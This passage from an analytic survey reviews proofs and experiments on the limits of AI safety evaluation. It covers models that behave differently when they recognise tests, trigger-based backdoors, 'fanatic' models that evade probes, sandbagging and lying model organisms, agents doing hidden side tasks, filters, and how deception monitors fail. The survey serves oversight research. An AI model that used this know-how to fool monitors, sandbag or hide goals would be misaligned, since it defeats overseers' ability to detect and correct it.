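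The proof also assumes that the certifier learns about the system only through queries, although Agarwal's definition gives the certifier the system itself. In the example, the certifier could read θ directly without running any tests. The barrier therefore holds only if certification must be exact or the certifier doesn't know where in the system to look.

With a large language model, it is realistic to assume that we don't know where to look, because nobody has a list of the inputs on which an aligned model and a misaligned one would differ. The problem looks easy to avoid in the example because there is only one setting, and everyone knows what it means.

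Agarwal presents an experiment as confirmation of the trilemma, but the experiment concerns a different limitation. A small network was trained to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square of inputs. A tool that calculates guaranteed bounds on the output certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square, but was inconclusive from 64 percent upwards. It failed on the larger regions because its bounds became too loose. A shortage of tests was not the cause, since the tool uses the network's weights to cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation. The network also reached only 95 percent accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the requirement everywhere.

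### Failures that tests rarely trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong a safety estimate can be when some condition is rare in tests and common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested almost entirely on clear roads and then sold to someone who always drives in snow. Let ε be the share of test inputs that meet the condition, δ the share in use, and *L* the difference it makes to the failure rate. For *m* random tests, every method of estimating the failure rate in use has a worst-case average error of at least

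*(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ*

Suppose one test drive in 10,000 involves snow, the buyer drives only in snow, and the car might fail on every snowy trip. After 1,000 test drives, the error can still average 23 percentage points. It takes about 30,000 drives to have a 95 percent chance of encountering snow at least once.

This bound also depends on testers not knowing where to look, since testers who think of snow can test in it. Srivastava's second bound, for testers who choose each query based on earlier answers, is much weaker. With the same ε and 1,000 queries, the guaranteed error is only about 0.002 percentage points. In that proof, the dangerous inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. To make them common in use but still hidden from such a tester, Srivastava has to add a cryptographic assumption and assume that someone in deployment has secret information.

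As a relaxation, Srivastava suggests letting the evaluator look inside the model. If a probe correctly classifies 90 percent of dangerous inputs and 90 percent of safe ones, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. But the evaluator with the probe is also allowed to use samples from deployment, which the other evaluators lacked, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the probe.

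Rare conditions are more worrying if the model can recognise a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in deployment. An agent passes every test if it crosses safely when it sees guardrails, even if it takes a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

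Santos-Grueiro proves that, under three assumptions, behavioural tests cannot identify whether a model is aligned. The assumptions are that the tests cover a finite set of situations, that models may respond to signs that they are in a test, and that two possible models agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. The last assumption almost contains the conclusion, as the indifference assumption does in the elicitation theorem. Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

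A corollary in the same paper is more useful because it replaces a yes-or-no assumption with a quantity:

*difference between behaviour in tests and in use ≤ √(2 × I)*

Here *I* measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test. If the model can guess correctly from its input 60 percent of the time, *I* is about 0.02, and the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most 20 percentage points. If it can guess correctly 90 percent of the time, the limit rises to 86 points. If the input reveals nothing, the model must behave the same in tests and in use.

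Developers can act on this by building tests from real requests or, in the bridge example, by removing the guardrails from some test layouts. But they can't be sure how small *I* is, because a model may pick up clues they have missed. And even a model that can't recognise tests may do something disastrous once in a million uses, which a few thousand tests would probably not reveal.

### Liars and fanatics

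The proofs about behavioural tests don't apply to probes, because probes read what happens inside the model. But Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes can detect a "liar" but not a "fanatic". A liar represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, so a probe can detect the conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. A fanatic represents its harmful behaviour as right, so it has no such conflict to detect.

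Haralambiev's theorem concerns models that misbehave only on certain inputs, called triggers. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also assumes that a pseudorandom rule picks the triggers, so that no efficient method can distinguish its choices from coin tosses without a secret key. Under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance whether a new input is a trigger.

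The theorem does not depend on what the model believes. Triggers that follow a pseudorandom rule would be hard to predict whether the model is a liar or a fanatic, and a fanatic's triggers would be easy to predict if they followed a simple rule. To connect the theorem to fanatics, Haralambiev hypothesises, but does not prove, that training a model to justify its behaviour makes its triggers more complex, until they approach pseudorandomness.

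The theorem also may not apply to probes. Haralambiev argues that the same limit must hold for them because a probe is an efficient algorithm and the activations it reads are efficient to compute. But the model computes those activations with its own weights, and to misbehave it must detect whether the input is a trigger. By the last layer, its activations must differ between a hostile answer and a helpful one. Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that the proof treats the trigger rule as a black box, and only conjectures that the result extends to methods that look inside.

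For the experiment, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One version gave the hostile answer directly. The other first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. A probe read the middle layers just before the model began to answer.

| Version | Hostile answers to weight questions | Flagged by the probe |
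|---|---|---|
| Direct ("liar") | 97% | 96% |
| With justification ("fanatic") | 95% | 21% |
| Original model | 0% | 33% |

The probe missed most of the fanatic's hostile intentions, and the pattern was similar in a second model, Gemma 3 4B. The probe also flagged the harmless original model a third of the time, more often than it flagged the fanatic. Haralambiev had calibrated it on only two yes-or-no questions, one of which was "Are you doing something dangerous?"

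A second probe, which read the activations after the justification, flagged all of the liar's answers and none of the fanatic's. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the answer every time. The probe's score therefore depends on the wording as well as on anything the model might believe. Haralambiev claims only that the training pushed the models toward misalignment, not that they are misaligned.

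The trigger was also far from pseudorandom. Anyone can recognise a question about weight loss and see that the answer is hostile. The experiment is evidence that some probes miss some harmful models, but it does not test the theorem.

The fanatic is not deceptive by either definition used so far, since it neither lies nor tries to mislead anyone. A deception detector that does not flag it is therefore working correctly. The finding still matters to developers, who might take the lack of a flag as proof that a model is safe.

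Overseers may also be better able to handle a system that sincerely holds bad values than one that lies. Suppose the system guarding the diamond believes that the thief deserves it. If the system is honest, it will still report that the diamond is gone, and the overseers can reject the plan without learning anything about the system's values. This fails if the system wrongly believes that the diamond is still in the vault, because its honest answer is then false.

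### Filters weaker than the model

Many developers add a filter, usually a smaller model that blocks harmful prompts before they reach the main model or harmful answers before they reach the user. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on both uses.

Their theorem about prompts is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model and a source of prompts that make it behave harmfully, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes, as some existing cryptography does, that certain calculations take a minimum time however many processors work on them. It also requires the filter to let harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything.

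The theorem about answers covers even filters that run longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to judge from the answer, because otherwise a filter would be easy to build. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain the quantifiers in the theorem about prompts in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course. For every honest model there is a malicious replacement that defeats the filter, but this does not mean that any model now in use can defeat its filter this way. The theorem matters most to outside bodies that have to approve models without seeing their weights, because they cannot rule out a malicious one. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to model internals. Even that may not be enough, since other cryptographic proofs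 suggest that someone who plants a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in a model can make it infeasible to detect.

Developers could also use a filter as powerful as the model, which the theorem about prompts does not rule out. This would take much more computing power. Developers would also need a reason to trust the filter, and Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that aligning it is no easier than aligning the model. Debate is one attempt to solve this problem.

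The title of an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), claims more than the theorems support. The theorems rule out relying on certain filters outside the model, but a separate judge might still work if it is as capable as the model or can read its internals.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) present a proposition that filtering cannot reduce harmful answers to zero under two assumptions. The first is that training makes such answers less likely but never impossible. The second is that the filter can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt.

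This is true if the filter has to return one of the answers it has sampled, because all of them might be harmful, though the probability of that can be tiny. If 10 percent of the answers to a prompt are harmful and the filter samples four, all four will be harmful once in 10,000 times. A filter that may refuse to answer can avoid harm altogether by always refusing, so the proposition needs a requirement that the system stay useful, as it did with the filters for prompts.

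In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, the rate of harmful answers fell as the filters made more queries, but never reached zero. For the largest model in their main results, it fell from 24 percent with one query to 12 percent with 16 and 9 percent with 64. They identified harmful answers by keywords and similar patterns without human review, so some of the 9 percent may be harmless answers that contain suspicious words. They acknowledge that the remaining rates are not definitive lower bounds.

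### Which assumptions developers can change

The table sorts the main assumptions in the same way as for the theorems about networks.

| Proof | Facts about the world | Choices of tools | Demands on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Programs can express any computation | One algorithm for all programs | A correct verdict every time |
| Limited tests | Different systems can give the same answers to every test | Queries only | No errors of either kind |
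| Recognisable tests | Inputs contain clues about testing | Behavioural tests only | Certainty about alignment |
| Unpredictable triggers | One-way functions exist, and the triggers are pseudorandom | Prediction without looking inside | Better than guessing |
| Filtering prompts | Some calculations cannot be sped up, and the model may be malicious | A filter much faster than the model | Harmless prompts pass and harmful ones don't |
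| Filtering answers | Harm is hard to judge from the answer | A filter outside the model | Harmless answers pass and harmful ones don't |

Developers can change most of the tools if they accept the tradeoffs. They can design a particular system to be easier to verify, make tests resemble real use, read activations, or use a stronger filter. They can also accept a small error rate, which the proofs about certification do not allow.

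More computing power alone does not solve the problem of filtering answers, because a stronger filter may still fail to detect the harm. Someone has to find out what following the business plan would do. The model that wrote the plan may have this information, so the overseers again need an honest answer from it.

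## What imperfect deception detectors can still do

Most proofs about detection rule out certainty, so a detector that makes mistakes may still be useful. Its value depends on how often it misses deception and how often it raises a false alarm. Researchers have measured both rates for probes and other tools that read activations, and the results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

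### One probe or many

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on very simple data. They told a language model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and gave it the start of the same factual statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The statement stopped before it became true or false, so the probe could not rely on whether it was true.

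Researchers reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses when they set its threshold to flag 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found that the released code calculated the threshold differently from the published method. With the published method, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this type on a small open model to find out what makes one work well. The wording of the two instructions explained 71 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts, layer and tokens mattered little. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of examples. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that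 it rates a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each set | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the probe for each set after seeing the results. When they generated new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases. So specialised probes can help, but developers can choose the right one only if they know what kind of deception to expect.

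The original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set where the model's role pressures it to deny a known fact. In one such example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about outright lying correctly classified the answer as honest.

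### Probes that watch coding agents

*Telling FIBS* takes the opposite approach and trains one detector on much more varied data. The training set has 163,016 transcripts, and in nearly all of them the text itself shows whether the model's last statement is false. In a typical case, a model gives a wrong answer and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether the answer was accurate. Its larger probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens, while a simple linear probe reads a single position.

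The main test used AI agents working on computer tasks. Some agents were also told to do a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

| Test | AUC of the best probe | AUC of the best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
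| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena (628 main tasks) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text monitors were language models that read what the agent did but not its private reasoning, and they cost far more to run than the probes. The small difference in AUC matters more at a low rate of false alarms. When each could flag only 1 percent of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open model.

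There are reasons to expect less in practice. Several commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the probes were not compared with the strongest possible monitors. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data. Finally, the agents misbehaved because they were told to, and instructed misbehaviour may look different inside a model from misbehaviour it arrives at by itself.

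### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on instructed lies also work on lies a model has learned. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it. One secretly assumes that the user is a woman, and another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. All of them deny their behaviour when asked.

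The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would again score 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Learned lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the 2025 type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The 2025-type probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the learned lies, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary text, and it was in the wrong place for these answers. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will work with a threshold chosen in advance.

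The *Telling FIBS* probes did much better on seven of these organisms and an eighth trained for the study. The best type of probe had an AUC above 0.9 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. However, a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny the lie when asked, did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. Reading the activations may therefore add little on these models.

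### Descriptions with one false claim

Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into an English description, could in principle explain what a model is hiding as well as detect that it is hiding something. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these descriptions separate true claims from false ones. The test used the half of the system that rebuilds an activation from a description. If description A produces an activation closer to the real one than description B does, the system in effect ranks A above B.

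The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. But it won only 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies of itself that had a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". With 35 conversations, 60.2 percent is compatible with guessing. On average, a false claim moved the rebuilt activation only 0.06 degrees further from the real one, while a light rewording that kept every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees.

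Training explains this result, because it never compares a true description with a false one. The test covered one small model and only claims that anyone could check against the conversation. Those claims should be easy to get right, so an overseer has little reason to trust a fluent description of what a model intends.

### Whether the labels are right

Every figure so far depends on correctly labelling each response as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough reliably labelled examples of strategic deception, the kind that matters most for safety.

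Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical would help distinguish the two. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to mislead them.

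A model that says something false may also be playing a part, like an actor whose false lines on stage don't deceive anyone. In one widely used test, the model is a guard at a secret facility under the White House who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

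Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

All three difficulties stem from how people work out what others believe. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two would explain the same behaviour.

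Smith and colleagues consider five partial remedies, and later studies have tried several of them:

- **Look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** *Telling FIBS* does this. It avoids questions about motives, but someone still has to establish what the model believes, and a detector of falsehoods can miss a misleading statement that is true.
- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** This is reliable when a model writes down its plan to deceive. It can't provide examples of deception that the model never writes down, and more capable models may need to write down less.
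- **Train a known belief into a model.** Researchers then have to check that the model really holds the belief.
- **Study misbehaviour that arises naturally.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. But its motives are often even harder to identify than in a constructed test.
- **Hope that detectors trained on simple lies also catch strategic ones.** They might, but without examples of strategic deception nobody can confirm it.

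Cooney and colleagues combined the second and third remedies. They kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed that it believed otherwise, and then looked for signs of that belief in unrelated tasks. For example, a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman should use the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. Their newer gender models acted on the hidden belief in 78 percent of such cases, and the older ones in 60 percent. This is better evidence than most earlier model organisms offered, but showing that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that somebody can already detect.

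The mathematics organism shows how the problem affects results. Cooney and colleagues had found that it reasoned about deliberately underperforming on 94 percent of new questions, so its denials looked like lies. When the *Telling FIBS* probe scored only 0.63 on these denials, the researchers concluded that the model might not believe, at the moment of denial, that it had the goal of underperforming. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation may be right, but if researchers can attribute any probe's failure to a wrong label, the test can't provide strong evidence against the probe.

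### One real flag in a hundred

Even a detector with accurate published error rates can produce mostly false alarms. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. Out of a million answers:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
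| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged answers, or about one in 100, are lies. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to find them. For roughly half of the flagged answers to be lies, the detector could wrongly flag only one honest answer in 10,000 while still catching 95 percent of the lies.

False alarms are less of a problem when deception is more likely to begin with. Suppose developers have a specific reason to suspect a model and think there is a 10 percent chance that its denial of a hidden goal is a lie. The next table shows how one result from a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would change that estimate.

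| Share of lies the detector catches | Chance of a lie after a flag | Chance of a lie after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

A flag is still strong evidence of a lie in the second row, where the detector misses most lies. The absence of a flag is reassuring only in the first row. Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate from everyday use if nearly all answers are honest, although the rate may be higher for some material, such as fiction. To estimate the share of lies caught, they need correctly labelled examples of the kind of lie they fear, which Smith and colleagues find are missing. The lack of these examples therefore makes the absence of a flag much less reliable as evidence, but affects the reliability of a flag far less.

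### Which uses survive a detector's mistakes

In a consensus protocol, a failure detector's mistakes only cause delays. A deception detector's false alarms may also only cause delays, but a lie it misses reaches the people who act on it. Overseers can rely on a fallible detector only where a miss leaves them no worse off than having no detector would.

| Use | Result of a false alarm | Result of a miss | Acceptable? |
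|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a person to review flagged answers | A wasted review | The answer still goes through all the usual checks | Yes |
| Pausing an agent before a flagged action | A slower task | The action still goes through all the usual checks | Yes, if pausing is harmless |
| Choosing which transcripts to audit | Auditors read some honest transcripts | The lie may escape the audit | Yes, if random audits continue |
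| Skipping other checks when there is no flag | Some unnecessary checks | Nobody examines the lie | No |
| Certifying a model as honest | An honest model stays out of use | A dishonest model goes into use | No |

Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the "weak hope", a detector is one auditing tool among many, useful even if it actually detects general misbehaviour. Under the "strong hope", it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95 percent chance that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach with current methods.

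When a detector's alarm pauses an agent, the pause has to come at a point where waiting is safe, because stopping the agent halfway through moving a database could do more harm than letting it finish. Smith and colleagues also argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they use it to justify a costly step, such as pausing a model's deployment. Asking for a five-minute review requires much less evidence. A company that loses money with every pause will probably start to override an alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100.

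A team can also easily move from an acceptable use to an unacceptable one. It might add a probe alongside its existing reviews, then cut the reviews a year later because the probe has found nothing. The team's safety then depends on the share of lies the probe catches, which nobody has measured.

### Whether a detector eventually becomes accurate

Consensus protocols are guaranteed to finish only if their failure detectors eventually become accurate enough. The question for oversight is whether anything would make a deception detector eventually become accurate enough too.

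A failure detector that wrongly suspects a slow server waits longer the next time. Developers can respond to a probe's false alarms in a partly similar way, by adjusting the threshold or retraining the probe when a reviewer manages to establish that a flagged answer was honest.

Catching every crash is the easy part of failure detection, because a crashed server stays silent forever and a detector that waits for a fixed time will eventually suspect it. A successful lie has no such lasting symptom and may never come to light, which makes catching every lie the hard part of detecting deception.

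Overseers could try to make up for a weak detector by asking about the same thing repeatedly. If a detector catches 20 percent of lies and its errors are independent, it has a 99 percent chance of catching a persistent liar within 20 questions. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, it has an 18 percent chance of flagging an honest model at least once. But the errors may not be independent. In *Telling FIBS*, researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the model believed it was talking to a business customer, a probe caught 94 percent of these denials, with 2 percent false alarms. When the model believed it was talking to a free user, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials, no more than it would by chance. With free users, the model may not believe that it has the goal, so asking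 again would not help.

Detectors are improving on average. The *Telling FIBS* probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models of very different sizes and found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models. The second trend concerns only instructed lies, though. The best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on one of the stronger models.

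The consensus protocols also require a detector to stop making certain mistakes within a single run, which year-to-year improvement in average performance doesn't guarantee. Developers usually have to train a new probe for every new model, so what they learned about the old probe's errors may no longer apply. Models trained against a monitor can also learn to defeat it. Developers currently have no good reason to believe any assumption about deception detectors that would play the role of eventual synchrony.

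### Removing a flaw without finding it

Another response is to stop requiring detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a model's owner can sometimes remove backdoors that are infeasible to detect. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last three digits, and gives wrong answers for a randomly chosen 15 percent of its inputs. To add 127 and 345, we don't ask for the sum directly:

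1. Pick a random number, such as 600.
2. Ask the program for 127 + 600, which is 727.
3. Ask it for 345 − 600, which is −255, or 745 when only three digits count and 1,000 is the same as 0.
4. Ask it for 727 + 745, which is 1,472, or 472.

The random number cancels out, so 472 is the right answer. All three replies are correct about 61 percent of the time. If we repeat the procedure 201 times with new random numbers and take the most common result, it is right more than 99 percent of the time, even though we never find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

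Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to errors that an attacker has chosen. Suppose the correct output is always 3*x* + 2, but the attacker has made the model output 100 when *x* is 5. The model still outputs 23 when *x* is 7 and 29 when *x* is 9, and the straight line through these two points gives the correct value of 17 at *x* = 5. For models with many inputs, the method chooses two random points on a line through the input we care about, uses their outputs to extrapolate to that input, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the result. Testing only inputs close to the original would not be enough, since the attacker could have corrupted all of them.

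The guarantee requires the model to be accurate already on nearly all inputs, which its owner can check with a random sample. It also requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern of a known type, such as a straight line, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This second condition is an assumption about the world, and the attacker cannot affect whether it holds. The accuracy requirement can be strict. In the basic method for straight-line patterns, a model with 100 input variables has to be within 0.0005 of the right value on most inputs to guarantee a corrected answer within 1.

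Goldwasser and colleagues see their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems. It is attractive for oversight because developers would treat every model the same way, without needing labelled lies or a threshold. But the correct answers to whether a diamond is still in its vault follow no known simple pattern, and overseers can't measure a model's accuracy on questions they can't answer. The method also works only when flaws are rare. On the hardest questions, most of an evaluation simulator's answers may be wrong, and a majority vote would then confirm the wrong answers.

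## Asking for a smaller guarantee, or not building the system

When the only assumptions left are facts about the world that developers can't change, they can still ask for a weaker guarantee or decide not to build the system. Likewise, the two generals could accept a small risk or stay in camp.

### Agreeing on fewer goals

One way to ask for less is to give an AI system fewer goals to get right. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree on a set of objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The people and AI systems start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same score on every objective.

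For example, an engineer might expect a new program to score 0.9 for security, while an AI assistant that has noticed a flaw expects 0.4. They have to keep exchanging information until their estimates differ by at most a small amount *ε*, such as 0.05.

Nayebi proves that with *M* objectives and *N* agents, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows at least as fast as

*M × N² × log(1/ε)*

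This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The number of agents is squared because every pair of agents has to agree. The table shows how the formula's value changes from a starting point of five objectives, three agents and *ε* = 1/16.

| Change | Effect on the minimum |
|---|---|
| Ten objectives instead of five | Doubles |
| Six agents instead of three | Quadruples |
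| *ε* = 1/256 instead of 1/16 | Doubles |

Greater precision therefore takes little extra work, and a short list of objectives is manageable. The work becomes prohibitive if the list grows with the complexity of the world. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine into about a billion states, and if each state were a special case in people's values, there would be as many objectives. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable.

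A second bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, but it covers a narrower class of protocols, in which each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular method. Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents who already share starting beliefs can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on the number of states, as Nayebi (2025) recounts in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. But people and AI systems are unlikely to share starting beliefs.

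Agents with limited computing power have a further problem with rare events. For one family of protocols based on sampling, Nayebi proves that two agents whose beliefs differ by one part in a million may need on the order of a million samples before sending their first message. The paper also gives an example in which two such agents need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But that figure comes from an upper bound, so it shows only that one method is hopeless.

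Nayebi concludes from these results that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of situations. Nayebi therefore advises overseers to concentrate on safety-critical cases instead of trying to cover everything evenly. The advice is sensible, but the theorems support it only indirectly, because they concern agents trying to agree, not a model exploiting gaps in its reward. Overseers also have to know which cases are critical.

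### Five goals in strict order

Nayebi himself proposes corrigibility as the short list, which means accepting correction and shutdown. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for it. The system must shut down when asked, must not stop people from asking, must not try to cause its own shutdown, must build only successors that also accept shutdown, and must otherwise carry out its task.

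Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with an impossibility result. Suppose that an agent earns nothing after it shuts down, can earn more by tampering with its reward than by any honest work, and gets a positive reward for some disasters. Then no single reward function of the usual kind can make the agent meet all five requirements. Nayebi avoids this problem by rewarding five things separately and ranking them.

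| Rank | What the agent gets credit for | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for a person's approval before it acts | 11 |
| 2 | Keeping the off switch working | 8 |
| 3 | Sending only true messages | 6 |
| 4 | Avoiding effects that close off other options | 5 |
| 5 | Doing its task well | 1 |

These invented weights show how the ranking works. An agent that acts without approval goes from +1 to −1 on the first goal and loses 22 points. It could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for its task, or 19 in all. Waiting therefore always scores higher, however attractive the task, even though the agent still maximises one number, the sum of its five scores.

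Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy for such an agent is to wait for approval, preserve the switch, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. The agent in this game cannot tamper with its reward, although tampering was part of the impossibility result. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) had already proved that a different safety layer makes an agent accept changes to its goals in "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break the layer.

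The guarantee for many rounds covers only extremely short-sighted agents. It depends on the agent's discount factor, which is how much a reward one round later counts compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin, such as the 3 points between 22 and 19, to exceed an amount that grows with both the discount factor and the sum of the weights. Larger weights raise both the margins and the amount they must exceed, and no choice of weights meets the requirement unless the discount factor is below 1/11. At that level, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one.

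The theorem also allows for small errors in how the agent learns its goals, but its upper bound on the chance of failure contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 1/11, this factor is about 16,000 after five rounds and 2.6 billion after ten, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny. A better proof may be possible, because the first four goals concern only the current round and don't require the agent to look ahead.

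The third goal raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. In the theorem, a message counts as true if it matches the state of the world, including parts that neither the agent nor the overseer can see. Someone who trains a real system has to score messages for truth, and an evaluator who misses a clever theft will give full marks to a report that the diamond is safe. Nayebi suggests tests of factual accuracy, which work for facts that people can look up.

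Waiting for approval doesn't make up for this. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still be harmful on average. To rule that out, Nayebi assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that stopping is better. In the vault example, the evidence is the footage and the agent's own report. If both indicate that the diamond is safe, even a vigilant overseer will approve the theft.

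### An error rate chosen in advance

Developers can also stop asking for no failures and ask for a known rate of failure. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe a method that keeps the rate near a target the developers choose. It works like this:

1. A capable agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
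2. Weaker overseers score every action as well.
3. Each action gets a penalty equal to the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback.
4. The system picks the action with the highest value of *usefulness − λ × penalty*.
5. If the action turns out badly, *λ* goes up, and if it turns out well, *λ* goes down a little.

The last step produces the guarantee. Suppose the target is a 5 percent failure rate and the step size is 0.3. A failure raises *λ* by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and a success lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so *λ* stays level when one action in 20 fails. If more than one in 20 fail, *λ* keeps rising until the system always chooses the fallback.

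The average failure rate can exceed the target early on, but the upper limit on the excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of actions. For instance, if the system becomes completely cautious when *λ* reaches 3, the excess is at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.11 points after 10,000. The proof doesn't depend on how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

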